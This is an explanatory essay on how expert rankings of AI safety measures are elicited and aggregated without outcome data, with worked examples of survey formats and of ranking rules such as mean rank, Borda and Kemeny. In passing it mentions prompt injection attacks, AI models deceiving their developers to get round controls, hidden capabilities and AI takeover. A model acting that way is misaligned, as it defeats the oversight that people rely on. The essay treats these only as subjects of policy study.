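# How expert rankings of AI safety measures are made and combined when there are no outcome data

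## Why are AI safety measures ranked by expert judgement?

AI safety measures are actions meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. They include outside audits of models before release, filters that block dangerous answers, legal duties to report accidents, and research on detecting deception in models. Companies, governments and charitable funders have to choose among these measures because none can pay for them all.

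Suppose a regulator is considering thirty AI safety measures but has enough staff to introduce only four. It would like to know how much harm to expect with and without each one. Such estimates exist for seat belts and many medicines, but mostly not for AI safety measures, so the regulator asks experts to rank the thirty. Someone then combines their rankings into a single list, and the regulator starts with the measures at the top.

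Counting how often each measure is mentioned in print would be easier than asking experts, but it wouldn't show which measures work best. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected the measures proposed in 13 documents and placed 127 of them, about 15%, in the category of testing and auditing. It cautioned that frequently mentioned measures need not be important, and that rarely mentioned ones may simply be neglected. Ranking risks instead of measures also helps little, because the worst risk may be one that no available measure does much to reduce. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged how severe various AI risks are and who should take responsibility for them, but they were not asked which measures would work.

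### Why outcome data are missing

Outcome data are records of how much harm occurred with and without a measure. They are hard to collect, first, because the harms regulators fear most, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, are rare or have never happened. For example, a catastrophe might happen on average once in fifty years, and a measure might halve that rate to once in a hundred. If such events occur at random and at a steady rate, the chance of a decade with no catastrophe is about 82% without the measure and about 90% with it, so such a decade is almost no evidence either way. The period with no catastrophe would have to last about 230 years to be ten times more likely with the measure than without it.

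Good evidence on safeguards is hard to get even for lesser harms that happen all the time, such as fraud and fake intimate images, because developers deliberately use several safeguards at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, calls this practice defence-in-depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that when one fails another may hold. A company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, filter both what users type and what the model answers, and monitor the conversation. This is sensible engineering, but if nothing terrible happens, nobody can tell which layer helped, or whether any did.

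Medical trials measure a treatment's effect by comparing patients who receive it with patients who don't. AI offers few such comparisons. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in health care, finance and education around the world. When the developer of one of these models adds a safeguard, nearly all its users may get it at once. Comparing countries with different laws doesn't help much, because the same models are used across borders and a developer may choose to change its product everywhere. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that the baseline is also becoming harder to observe. Measuring how much AI adds to cyberattacks requires knowing what attacks look like without it, but attackers are building AI into their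 work in ways that outsiders cannot see. Estimates of what AI adds may therefore have to come from trials with recruited participants.

AI systems also change faster than records of outcomes accumulate. The best models improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. What a regulator learned about audits of chatbots in 2024 may not hold for autonomous agents in 2026. New transparency rules in the European Union, South Korea and California may eventually provide evidence, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to assess in detail how the rules would affect actual risk.

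Incident records only partly make up for the lack of outcome data because they cover failures, not the harms that safety measures prevented. Public databases now hold thousands of reports of AI systems doing harm, and the law has begun to require more, but a poisoning stopped by a filter is unlikely to appear in them. The databases also depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies, a limitation that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges for its own study of 1,901 incidents. Some industries reduce their reliance on records of actual harm by also collecting near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system of that kind for AI. The European Union's AI Act requires reports mainly of harm that has already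 occurred. California's SB 53 also requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get round their controls, even if nobody has yet come to harm.

Counting incidents over time does not make up for the lack of outcome data either. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two cases for 2024. For 2025 they found twelve entries, which they took to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the twelve concerned individual people, three were safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of them based on a company's statement about its own users. A raw count rises when journalists take more interest, when more people use the systems,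 or when each use becomes more harmful, and the count alone does not separate these causes. Aviation has the same problem after decades of practice. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), NASA warns that the voluntary reports it collects cannot be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend.

Mengesha and colleagues try to address this by estimating harm and use separately. If use grows while harm per use falls, they read this as a sign that existing safeguards are working. That comparison is about as close to outcome data as public sources come, but it covers all the safeguards together, so it doesn't help someone choose four out of thirty. When public figures don't support even a rough estimate, they ask specialists for a plausible range, and they give no estimate if that range spans more than a factor of a hundred.

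Laboratory tests of technical safeguards partly make up for the missing outcome data. A tester can attack a model a thousand times with a filter and a thousand times without it, then compare how many attacks succeed. Bengio and colleagues show that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, succeeded less and less often against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, though the success rate remained fairly high. However, these tests don't measure how many successful attacks would have led to injury or loss. The same report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict risk in use. Laws, such as whistleblower protections, cannot be tested in a laboratory at all.

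Bengio and colleagues conclude in their 2026 report that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of risk management practices "remains limited", partly because there is little incident reporting and monitoring. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update from the previous November, reached a similar conclusion about technical safeguards and attributed the uncertainty to a lack of shared ways to measure them. Policymakers therefore face what the 2026 report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave people exposed. A regulator who has to choose measures now must rely on somebody's judgement. Asking a panel of experts in a set way at least records that judgement, so others can examine how it was reached.

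### How judgements become a list

Ranking measures by expert judgement takes two steps, elicitation and aggregation. Elicitation is the procedure for collecting and recording the experts' judgements, including how the question is worded, what form the answers take, and whether the experts can see what the others think. Aggregation is the rule for combining those judgements into one result, such as averaging or majority vote.

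Collecting and combining expert judgements adds no knowledge that the experts lack. Jackson and colleagues note that fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies have used expert judgement where data were thin, but that it is slow to collect, prone to mental biases, and usually needs an experienced facilitator. They also note that experts rely on test results and past incidents, and struggle to give an informed answer without any such data. So the scarcity of outcome data, which is the reason for asking experts, also makes their answers less informed.

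Organisers produce expert rankings in three broad ways. One is to collect rankings anonymously and combine them with a fixed rule that gives every expert equal weight. Each expert ranks the measures alone, with ties allowed, and doesn't have to defend an opinion in front of colleagues.

Another way is group deliberation, in which experts who know each other's identities discuss the measures before producing a joint ranking or statement. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) started from the premise that there is a vast amount of work to do and limited resources to do it with. They interviewed senior specialists in AI and cybersecurity, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored the candidate priorities. Seven other experts judged how hard each priority would be to carry out. Participants in a workshop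 like this can change the candidates as well as their own opinions, for instance by redefining a vague proposal before anyone scores it.

Structured elicitation procedures control what experts learn from one another and when. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) ran a Delphi study for the research organisation RAND because it was uncertain how effective the legal and policy measures were. Their 24 US-based experts considered 11 categories of these measures over three rounds in early 2025. Other structured procedures ask for probabilities. Jackson and colleagues describe a method in which experts estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds at each step of an attack, and a computer simulation combines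 these estimates into a range of expected damage.

### What a ranking can claim

Suppose a regulator asks experts to rank AI safety measures, and third-party audits come first. As a statement of belief, the ranking means that audits came first when the experts' views were combined. A reader may assume that most of the experts individually ranked audits first, and the regulator will be tempted to treat the ranking as a prediction that audits would reduce harm more than any other measure on the list.

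A measure can top a combined ranking without being any expert's first choice. If three experts each put a different measure first and all put audits second, averaging the places can put audits at the top of the combined list. The list correctly summarises what the experts believe, but it would be a mistake to call it a consensus that audits are best.

Experts can agree with one another and still be wrong. Suppose that over the next ten years a duty to report incidents would prevent ten serious accidents and audits would prevent two. If ten experts compare the two measures and all prefer audits, they agree completely and are all wrong. This could happen to competent experts if, for example, all ten had read the same persuasive paper about audits in banking, in which case their votes would be one piece of evidence counted ten times. A second panel that splits six to four in favour of reporting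 agrees far less, but its majority is right. A regulator who saw only the votes would trust the first panel because its members agree more.

Agreement among experts carries some weight when they reached the same view independently, but a count of votes doesn't show whether they did. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports a survey on what companies should do when trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human abilities. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied, and on average they agreed with all 50 statements about what these companies should do. Support reached 98% for assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities, and having third parties audit models. The survey is good evidence that the respondents shared an outlook in 2023, but it doesn't show whether any of the practices reduces harm. Agreement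 with all 50 is also little help to a regulator that can require only four.

Where some data exist, researchers can compare them with the experts' ranking. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes a list of security risks in applications built on language models. The list combines a ranking by about 29 practitioners with incident records, and the two agree only weakly. This doesn't show that the practitioners were wrong, because the records under-detect some risks more than others. The compilers gave the practitioners' ranking three-quarters of the weight. For three of the risks, the records were too poor to use, so the practitioners' vote alone decided the position. Researchers can test forecasters on questions whose answers arrive later, but they can seldom check a ranking of safety measures this way.

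The regulator needs to know how many accidents each measure would prevent, and even an accurate ranking doesn't show this. Suppose measure A costs as much as B and C together, and the true order is A, B, C. If they would prevent 100, 90 and 80 accidents, the regulator should buy B and C, assuming their effects add up, and prevent 170. If they would prevent 100, 20 and 10, the ranking would be the same, but the regulator should buy A.

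Scores with decimal places can hide how much a ranking depends on judgement. *Expert Survey* (2025), which covers research priorities in AI reliability and security, multiplies average ratings for importance and tractability (how readily work on the topic could make progress) to give a "promise" score out of 25. One of the leading research areas scored 20.19 based on ratings from four experts, and the oversight and monitoring of AI agents scored 19.70 based on ratings from nine. If one of the four had rated importance one point lower, the first area's average importance rating would have fallen from 4.75 to 4.50 and its score to 19.13, reversing the order. A score of 20 also does not mean twice the reduction in harm of a score of 10, because the scores come from rating scales rather than counts of accidents.

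## What are experts asked, and how does the question shape the ranking?

Before the regulator can collect rankings, it has to decide what to ask. An expert's beliefs about thirty measures are detailed and uneven, and any form can record only part of them. The same beliefs can therefore produce different rankings on different forms.

Take one expert and four measures. She thinks that over the next ten years third-party audits would prevent 40 serious accidents, a duty to report incidents 35, filters on a model's answers 12, and emergency drills 2. She also thinks that audits and filters already have about as much money as they can use, that incident reporting has hardly any, and that drills would be cheap to improve. Under six common formats she might answer like this:

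| Format | Audits | Incident reporting | Filters | Drills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the measure would reduce harm | Strongly agree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree | Agree |
| Choice of the best two | Chosen | Chosen | – | – |
| Importance × tractability, each from 1 to 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Full ranking, ties allowed | 1st equal | 1st equal | 3rd | 4th |
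| Best and worst | Best | – | – | Worst |
| More or less money than now | Same | Much more | Less | More |

On an agreement scale, the expert judges each measure separately, by whether it meets some standard of her own. This takes little effort, but she can give every measure the top mark. Here she gives audits and filters the same answer, although she expects audits to prevent more than three times as many accidents as filters.

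Asking an expert to pick a fixed number of measures forces her to leave some out, but it still gives only a coarse ranking. If she picks ten measures out of 27, she orders 170 of the 351 possible pairs and leaves the other 181 tied, because the form doesn't show which of her ten she likes best or which measure she would have picked eleventh.

Rating importance and tractability separately distinguishes how much a problem matters from how far money would help with it, but the organiser decides to multiply the two ratings. Drills and audits therefore tie at 10 in the table, although the expert never said they were equally good choices.

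A full ranking covers every pair of measures. The expert can tie measures, as she does with audits and reporting because 40 and 35 are too close for her to say which is better. A tie can also mean that she has no idea which is better, and whoever combines the rankings needs a rule for counting ties. A full ranking doesn't show how far apart the measures are, and ranking 27 of them properly is hard work.

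Best-and-worst choices, a format used in market research, split the work of ranking into small pieces. The organiser shows a few measures at a time, and the expert marks the best and the worst. With four measures on the screen, these two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, leaving only the middle two unordered. After enough screens, the organiser can score each measure by how often experts picked it as best minus how often they picked it as worst. The scores don't show whether even the top measure is worth adopting, because experts have to pick a best one on every screen.

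When an expert is asked whether a measure should get more or less money, her answer shows how she would change the current division of funds, not how much she thinks the measure is worth in total. For example, she might take money from filters and give some to drills, even though she expects filters to prevent six times as many accidents.

### When nearly everyone agrees

Three of the main surveys on AI safety use some form of agreement scale. The oldest is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 51 experts on what AGI companies should do. It scored answers from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), and the average over all 50 statements was 1.39. For a typical statement, about 85% of respondents agreed and fewer than 5% disagreed.

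Seven practices tied at 98% support, meaning all but one person supported each: risk assessments, capability tests, third-party audits, red teaming (staged attacks on a model to find its weaknesses), restrictions on use, monitoring of deployed systems, and internal review before publishing research.

The average scores separate the measures only slightly, from about 1.9 for risk assessments and capability tests to 1.7 for monitoring. This is a ceiling effect, which occurs when most answers crowd near the top of a scale and the scale cannot show differences above that point. If one expert thinks audits would prevent a hundred accidents and another thinks they would prevent five, the strongest answer either can give is "strongly agree". The difference between 1.8 and 1.9 amounts to about five of the 51 experts ticking "strongly" instead of "somewhat".

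The bottom of the list is more informative. Respondents were lukewarm about notifying other labs before a release (0.4), avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6) and letting labs scrutinise one another (0.7). But a low score may reflect the wording. A quarter of those who answered the statement on enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risks, chose "I don't know", and Schuett and colleagues suspect that many didn't recognise the term. The averages exclude these answers, so the statement's score of 1.0 comes only from people who felt able to judge it. One statement said labs should "strongly consider" a practice, while the others said labs should do it, and the softer phrase probably raised its score.

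Survey respondents took a median of 11 minutes and gave about 45 ratings each, or roughly 15 seconds a rating. That is enough time to recognise a sensible idea but hardly enough to compare it with 49 others.

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, had two evaluators assess the paper in 2025. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both rated it highly, but the evaluators also raised objections, which are quoted in the managers' post *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety*. One evaluator thought the sample might lean towards people who already favoured strict safety norms, and noted that over 40% of respondents worked at AGI labs. The same evaluator wrote that the statements captured "agreement in principle" and asked whether people would still back audits or red teaming if these significantly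 delayed product releases. The other pointed out that some statements came from the labs' own practices, so lab staff may have been endorsing what they already did. Another objection was that Schuett and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that labs need to improve their risk management, which is hard to derive from a survey of what people think labs should do.

The suspicion about lab staff has some support in the data, since they agreed more on average (1.54) than respondents from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). But academics, who had no practices of their own to defend, still averaged above "somewhat agree", so loyalty to one's employer explains only part of the result. The point about trade-offs seems to me more damaging, because a perfectly balanced sample answering the same question could have produced ratings just as close to the top of the scale.

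Schuett and colleagues do not appear to have replied in public, but they had already conceded much of this in their paper. They write that their choice of experts was probably biased towards people they knew, and that abstract wording probably raised agreement. They call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because regulators and standards bodies can take a widely supported idea and fill in the details later. This defence is fair if the aim is to find practices that hardly anyone opposes, but weaker if the aim is to choose among them.

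### Asking for effects and for a top ten

The next large survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), asked a more specific question. Experts rated whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce each of four risks named in the European Union's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. That made 108 ratings per person. Of the 303 experts invited, 76 finished. Another 29 started but did not finish, and the researchers excluded their partial answers.

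Opinions varied more than in 2023. Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% of respondents agreed that third-party audits before deployment would work, whereas 98% had said in 2023 that labs should have them. The mix of respondents also changed, which may explain part of the drop. In 2023, 25 of the 51 respondents worked at AGI labs, while in 2024 only about six of the 76 came from industry. But some of the drop probably comes from the change of question, because it is easier to say that a company ought to do something than to say that doing it would make a biological attack less likely.

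Uuk and colleagues also had every expert choose the combination of ten measures they thought would reduce the risks most. They then named as priorities the eight measures that more than 40% of experts had chosen and that more than 50% agreed would work against every one of the four risks.

| Priority measure | Agreement, lowest to highest across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and security information sharing | 70–91% |
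| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| External assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 59–79% |
| Risk thresholds that trigger a halt | 51–78% |
| Input and output filtering | 51–84% |

A measure needed to be only a little more popular than average to pass the 40% test, because if everyone picks ten measures out of 27, the average measure appears on 37% of the lists. Almost two-thirds of experts chose audits, well above the threshold.

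The last two measures in the table narrowly passed the 50% test. If all 76 experts count in the total, 51% is 39 people, and one fewer would have left the measure at exactly half and off the list. A bar of 60% would have kept five measures. So the count of eight priorities depends as much on where the researchers drew the line as on any gap in the experts' opinions.

Requiring support against all four risks also favours all-purpose measures. Removing knowledge of dangerous pathogens from a model might help greatly against biological weapons, but it could not pass if it did nothing about biased hiring. A regulator responsible only for biosecurity should use the ratings for that risk instead of the list of eight.

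The top-ten question gave a somewhat different order from the ratings. Banning high-stakes uses ranked higher when experts chose a set of ten, and the two measures that open models to outside researchers ranked lower. Experts choosing a set may avoid measures that overlap, so someone who has already chosen audits may see less need for researcher access, however good it is on its own. Uuk and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but warn that people may just have answered inconsistently because the survey was so complex.

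The form also offered the option "not feasible", for measures that science and engineering are not yet ready to carry out. No more than 9% of experts chose it for any measure, and the paper reports this as at least 91% considering each measure feasible. That figure seems to count experts who answered "I don't know" as considering the measure feasible. Identity checks on customers drew the 9%, although banks carry them out every day, so some respondents may have used the option to object that the measure was impractical.

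### Assuming that the measures work as intended

Uuk and colleagues told their experts to assume that each measure was required by law, that companies carried it out well, and that a capable regulator supervised them. Without this instruction, one expert might imagine a strict audit law and another a voluntary checklist, so they would be rating different things.

When experts are told to assume that each measure will be done well, their ranking ignores how likely that is, which matters to the regulator. Suppose audits would prevent 50 accidents if done well and a reporting duty would prevent 20, and neither would prevent any if done badly. Audits have a 20% chance of being done well, and reporting has a 90% chance. Experts who follow the instruction would rank audits first. A regulator who accounts for the chance of failure should rank reporting first, since it would prevent 18 accidents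 on average and audits only 10.

The assumption most favors measures that are easy to do badly. Audits are a likely example, because they depend on independent auditors with real expertise. Several participants complained that their ratings rested on large "ifs", and Uuk and colleagues accept that the survey may have overestimated the practical effect of some measures. They also left out costs, and they caution that a high percentage is not an endorsement, because an expert can believe that a measure would reduce a risk and still oppose adopting it.

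### When few experts rate each item

Uuk's experts rated everything, so a specialist in elections also gave a view on biological weapons unless she ticked "I don't know". For the *Expert Survey* of AI reliability and security research, Joe O'Brien, Jeremy Dolan and colleagues sorted technical research into 105 areas under 20 headings. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded. Each respondent instead chose the headings they knew about and rated only the areas under them.

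The survey measured each area's importance and tractability by asking experts how strongly they agreed with two statements. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

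The budget and time period in the question affect the ranking. Only two areas scored higher for importance than controlling access to a model's internal parameters (4.75 out of 5), but experts doubted that $10 million would achieve much there (2.75), and the area came 44th. If the question had specified $500 million over ten years, it might have come near the top. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately for funders with larger budgets, which is more useful than only reporting their low ranks.

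The larger difficulty is that each area got few ratings. The 53 experts made 546 assessments, or about five per area. Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with a promise score of 21.25. Its importance score was the maximum, 5.00, from three people. Its tractability score was 4.25, from four, so at least one person rated whether money would help but gave no usable rating of the problem's importance. Detecting hidden capabilities in models, the area with the most ratings, had sixteen on each question and came sixth with 18.59.

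An area is much more likely to get a perfect average from three raters than from sixteen. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of giving it a 5, three raters will all do so about 22% of the time, and sixteen will all do so about once in 3,500 times. Very low averages are also more likely with fewer raters, so areas with few ratings should be overrepresented at both ends of a ranking, even if experts think no better or worse of them than of other areas.

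The published table fits this pattern. Nine of the ranked areas had only three ratings on at least one question. Three of the nine are in the top twelve places, six are in the bottom nine, and none is in the 55 places between. Some of these extreme ranks are probably real, since the lowest areas concern the mathematical theory of deep learning, which is a long way from preventing disasters. But the table can't be used to tell which extremes are real and which are due to chance. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating their results as directional, and I would not choose between first and sixth place on this evidence.

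They also dropped the 29 of 105 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question. These included research on auditing mechanisms and every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. A reader who doesn't find auditing among the 76 ranked areas might conclude that experts thought little of it, when in fact too few of them rated it.

A missing rating can mean that the expert doesn't know the area, ran out of time, or thinks it too unpromising to form an opinion on. Averaging the available ratings assumes that the experts who gave no rating would have answered like those who did. This is doubtful when experts choose what to rate, because researchers tend to work on what they believe in. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting authors of leading papers in each area, so many respondents may have been rating their own field. The answers were anonymous, so there was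 no way to check.

Letting experts choose which areas to rate also means that different groups rate different areas. If researchers on agents often give fives and cryptographers rarely go above four, agent research will rank above cryptography even though nobody has compared the two. Having each expert rank a shared set of areas would avoid this, because a generous rater and a severe one can produce the same order.

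### More money or less

Funders often want to know where the next dollar should go, and a February 2026 survey asked a similar question. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders working on risks that could end human civilisation or permanently disempower humanity, asked attendees whether their community should direct more or fewer resources to various problems "on the current margin". Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers, scored from −2 for "much less" to 2 for "much more".

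Support was strongest for more work on people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. This scored 0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more of it. Work on AI systems themselves taking over scored slightly negative, at −0.14. The respondents were still worried about AI takeover, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Many may have thought that the problem already received a large share of the available money. One respondent explained that all the problems were extremely important, so the answers reflected which were most neglected.

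The average also combined opposing views. Attendees who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. A score near zero can come from general indifference or from opposing answers cancelling out, and only the distribution of answers shows which.

Respondents could read the question in two ways. Some may have assumed a growing budget and answered "more" to nearly everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another. A critic of the survey suggested that this explains the negative score. An average of the two kinds of answer doesn't match either reading. Asking everyone to divide 100 points among the problems would have removed the ambiguity, but the survey would have taken longer.

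The same critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views, and that prominent memos circulated before the meeting had argued for more attention to human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had moved several of the memos up the reading list, but neither side had the data to settle the dispute.

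Attendees could also name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top, while technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, with 15% choosing it. Of O'Brien's 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area of technical research highly for both importance and tractability. The two results are compatible, because a field can have many worthwhile projects and still seem less short of money than other fields to people who consider the whole budget. The groups also differed, since most of O'Brien's respondents were computer scientists.

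### Who writes the list

In any format, experts can rank only the options they are given, so the ranking depends on who writes the list and how. Schuett and colleagues took their 50 statements from labs' current and planned practices, published proposals, and conversations with experts and colleagues. Uuk and colleagues reviewed the literature and used their own judgement, guided by criteria such as whether experts had previously recommended a measure for similar risks and whether some companies already used it. Such criteria keep out fanciful ideas but also make it harder to include new ones.

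Surveys also borrow measures from earlier surveys. Uuk and colleagues cite the 2023 survey as a source for 15 of their 27 measures, including five of the eight priorities, and Noemi Dreksler worked on both papers. Audits and risk assessments ranked near the top in both surveys, but because of this overlap, the second result is less independent of the first than two separate samples of experts would suggest.

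Most surveys ask respondents to add items missing from the list. Schuett's respondents proposed 50 further practices, as many as the survey had started with, though only two of these came from more than one person. O'Brien's respondents suggested 16 more research areas. These additions come too late for anyone else to rate, so even excellent ones cannot appear in the ranking. Organisers can avoid this by collecting suggestions first and asking for ratings afterwards, which takes a second round.

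How broadly an item is worded can matter as much as whether it is on the list. Suppose 30% of experts would put incident reporting in their top ten, and a different 30% would put sharing of security information there. If an item needs 40% to count as a priority, neither qualifies on its own, but a single item covering both would reach 60%. In 2023 these were separate statements, scoring 1.7 and 1.5. When Uuk and colleagues combined them, the resulting item had the highest agreement of all.

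Uuk's "risk-focused governance structures" combine board risk committees, chief risk officers, sign-off by more than one person, ethics boards and internal audit teams. Schuett's respondents had rated four of these five separately, at 1.3 or 1.4, no better than average for that survey. In Uuk's preparatory survey of 15 people, ethics reviews and two-person sign-off had been among the five lowest-rated of 37 measures. Combined, the five structures became one of the eight priorities. They may work better together, but an expert who values only internal audit teams can select the whole bundle, so a regulator reading the result cannot tell which parts the experts supported.

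Vague items also have an advantage on an agreement scale. "Labs should assess risks before deployment" gives an expert nothing to object to, whereas a version that names the assessor, the deadline and the penalty gives her three things to dispute. Schuett and colleagues expected that more specific statements would have met with less agreement. An organiser can easily measure the effect by sending half the experts the broad item and the other half its specific parts, then comparing how the items rank.

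## How are anonymous rankings with ties combined into one list?

Once the regulator has settled the list of measures and their wording, each expert sends back a ranking, and someone has to combine the rankings into one list. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the method is hard because two careful analysts can use different methods and get different top measures from the same rankings.

### From private rankings to mid-ranks

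The organiser sends every expert the same measures in a different random order, so that no measure benefits from always being listed first. Each expert ranks them alone and may tie measures. The organiser then replaces the experts' names with code numbers, converts ties into numbers called mid-ranks, and combines the rankings with a rule that counts each one equally. She should announce the rule before she sees any rankings, so that she can't try several and choose the one that gives the result she prefers.

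Anonymity is often only partial. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned 29 experts about the future of European AI governance. The experts did not know who else was taking part, but the researchers did, because they had to check who had answered both rounds.

Consider an invented panel of five experts and four measures, A to D:

| Expert | Ranking | A | B | C | D |
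|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | A, then B and C level, then D | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | B, then C and D level, then A | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | B, C, D, A | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Mean rank** | | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| **Median rank** | | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |

The numbers in the expert rows are mid-ranks. Expert 2's B and C take up second and third place between them, so each gets the average, 2.5. In general:

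mid-rank = 1 + (number of measures above it) + ½ × (number of measures level with it)

With mid-ranks, each expert's ranks add up to the same total, which is 10 for four measures, however many ties the expert uses. Other ways of numbering ties can make the totals differ. If the organiser recorded Expert 4's ranking as 1, 2, 2, 3, Expert 4's last place would count as 3 and Expert 5's as 4, although both put A last. A's average would improve from 2.2 to 2.0 only because of the numbering.

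### Averaging the places

The mean rank of a measure is the sum of its mid-ranks divided by the number of experts, m:

mean rank of measure i = (r₁ᵢ + r₂ᵢ + … + rₘᵢ) / m

Here r₁ᵢ is the mid-rank that Expert 1 gives measure i, and so on. For B the mean rank is (2 + 2.5 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.7, the lowest of the four, and the combined order is B, A, C, D. Ordering by mean rank always gives the same list as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. With four options, the Borda count gives three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for fourth, and tied options share their points. B gets 11.5 points, A 9, C 7 and D 2.5. Ojanen and colleagues similarly added up each option's ranks to get an average order of importance, discounting partial answers.

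A measure's median rank is the middle value when its mid-ranks are sorted, or the average of the two middle values if the number of experts is even. A's mid-ranks are 1, 1, 1, 4 and 4, so its median is 1, and sorting by median rank gives the order A, B, C, D. The median doesn't depend on how low the minority ranks A. This protects the result from a few extreme answers but loses information, and in a list of 27 measures, several are likely to have the same median.

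So B ranks first by mean and A ranks first by median. A measure's mean rank is 1 plus the average number of measures that experts place above it, with a tie counting as half. Experts 4 and 5 each place three measures above A, for a total of six. Experts 1, 2 and 3 each place one measure above B, and Expert 2 also ties B with C, for a total of three and a half. A therefore has the worse mean rank, even though more experts place A above B than B above A.

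Now suppose the regulator removes C and D from the list, perhaps because a court has ruled them unlawful. The experts' views of A and B haven't changed, but the lowest possible rank is now 2, so A's mean rank becomes 1.4 and B's becomes 1.6. A now wins instead of B, even though C and D were never going to win.

This weakness matters for lists of safety measures because somebody has to decide how finely to divide the measures, as with the bundled governance structures that Uuk and colleagues put to their experts. If B, C and D were all audits, each by a different kind of firm, the two experts who like audits would push A down three places instead of one. An organiser could therefore lower a measure's combined rank unintentionally by splitting a rival measure into several.

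Experts can also manipulate mean ranks by misreporting their views. Suppose Experts 4 and 5 think A is the second-best measure. A wins with a mean rank of 1.4 if they rank the measures in the order B, A, C, D, but B wins if they put A last. The rankings alone can't show whether they put A last to help B or because they think A is useless or harmful.

The mean rank still has the advantage of reflecting how far apart experts place the measures. An expert who ranks A fourth probably thinks less of it, compared with B, than one who ranks it second. B is also the measure that nobody on the panel ranks below joint second, so a regulator who needs a measure that every faction can accept might reasonably start with B.

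### Counting pairs

The other family of rules compares measures two at a time and ignores their places in the rankings. Pairwise majority counts how many experts rank one measure above the other. In this panel, A beats B, C and D, each by three votes to two. A measure that beats every other one is called a Condorcet winner. B beats D by five votes to none. B beats C and C beats D by four votes to none, with one tie each. These majorities are consistent and give the list A, B, C, D.

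Majorities don't always fit together, so a rule based on pairs needs a way of settling conflicts. The mathematician John Kemeny's was to look for the list that disagrees least with the experts' own rankings. This requires a measure of disagreement between two rankings, including rankings with ties. *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties*, by Ronald Fagin and colleagues, proposed several. The one of interest here, which Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008) restate in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, goes through every pair of measures and charges 1 if the two rankings put the pair in opposite orders, and a penalty p, between 0 and 1, if the pair is level in one ranking but not in the other. With p set at ½:

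distance = (number of reversed pairs) + ½ × (number of pairs tied in exactly one of the rankings)

The Kemeny ranking is the list with the smallest total of these distances across all the experts. (Kemeny's original version uses 2 and 1 instead of 1 and ½, which doubles every total but leaves the winner the same.) Statisticians often call the Kemeny ranking the median ranking, which is confusing because ordering the measures by their median ranks can produce a different list, although the two lists are the same here.

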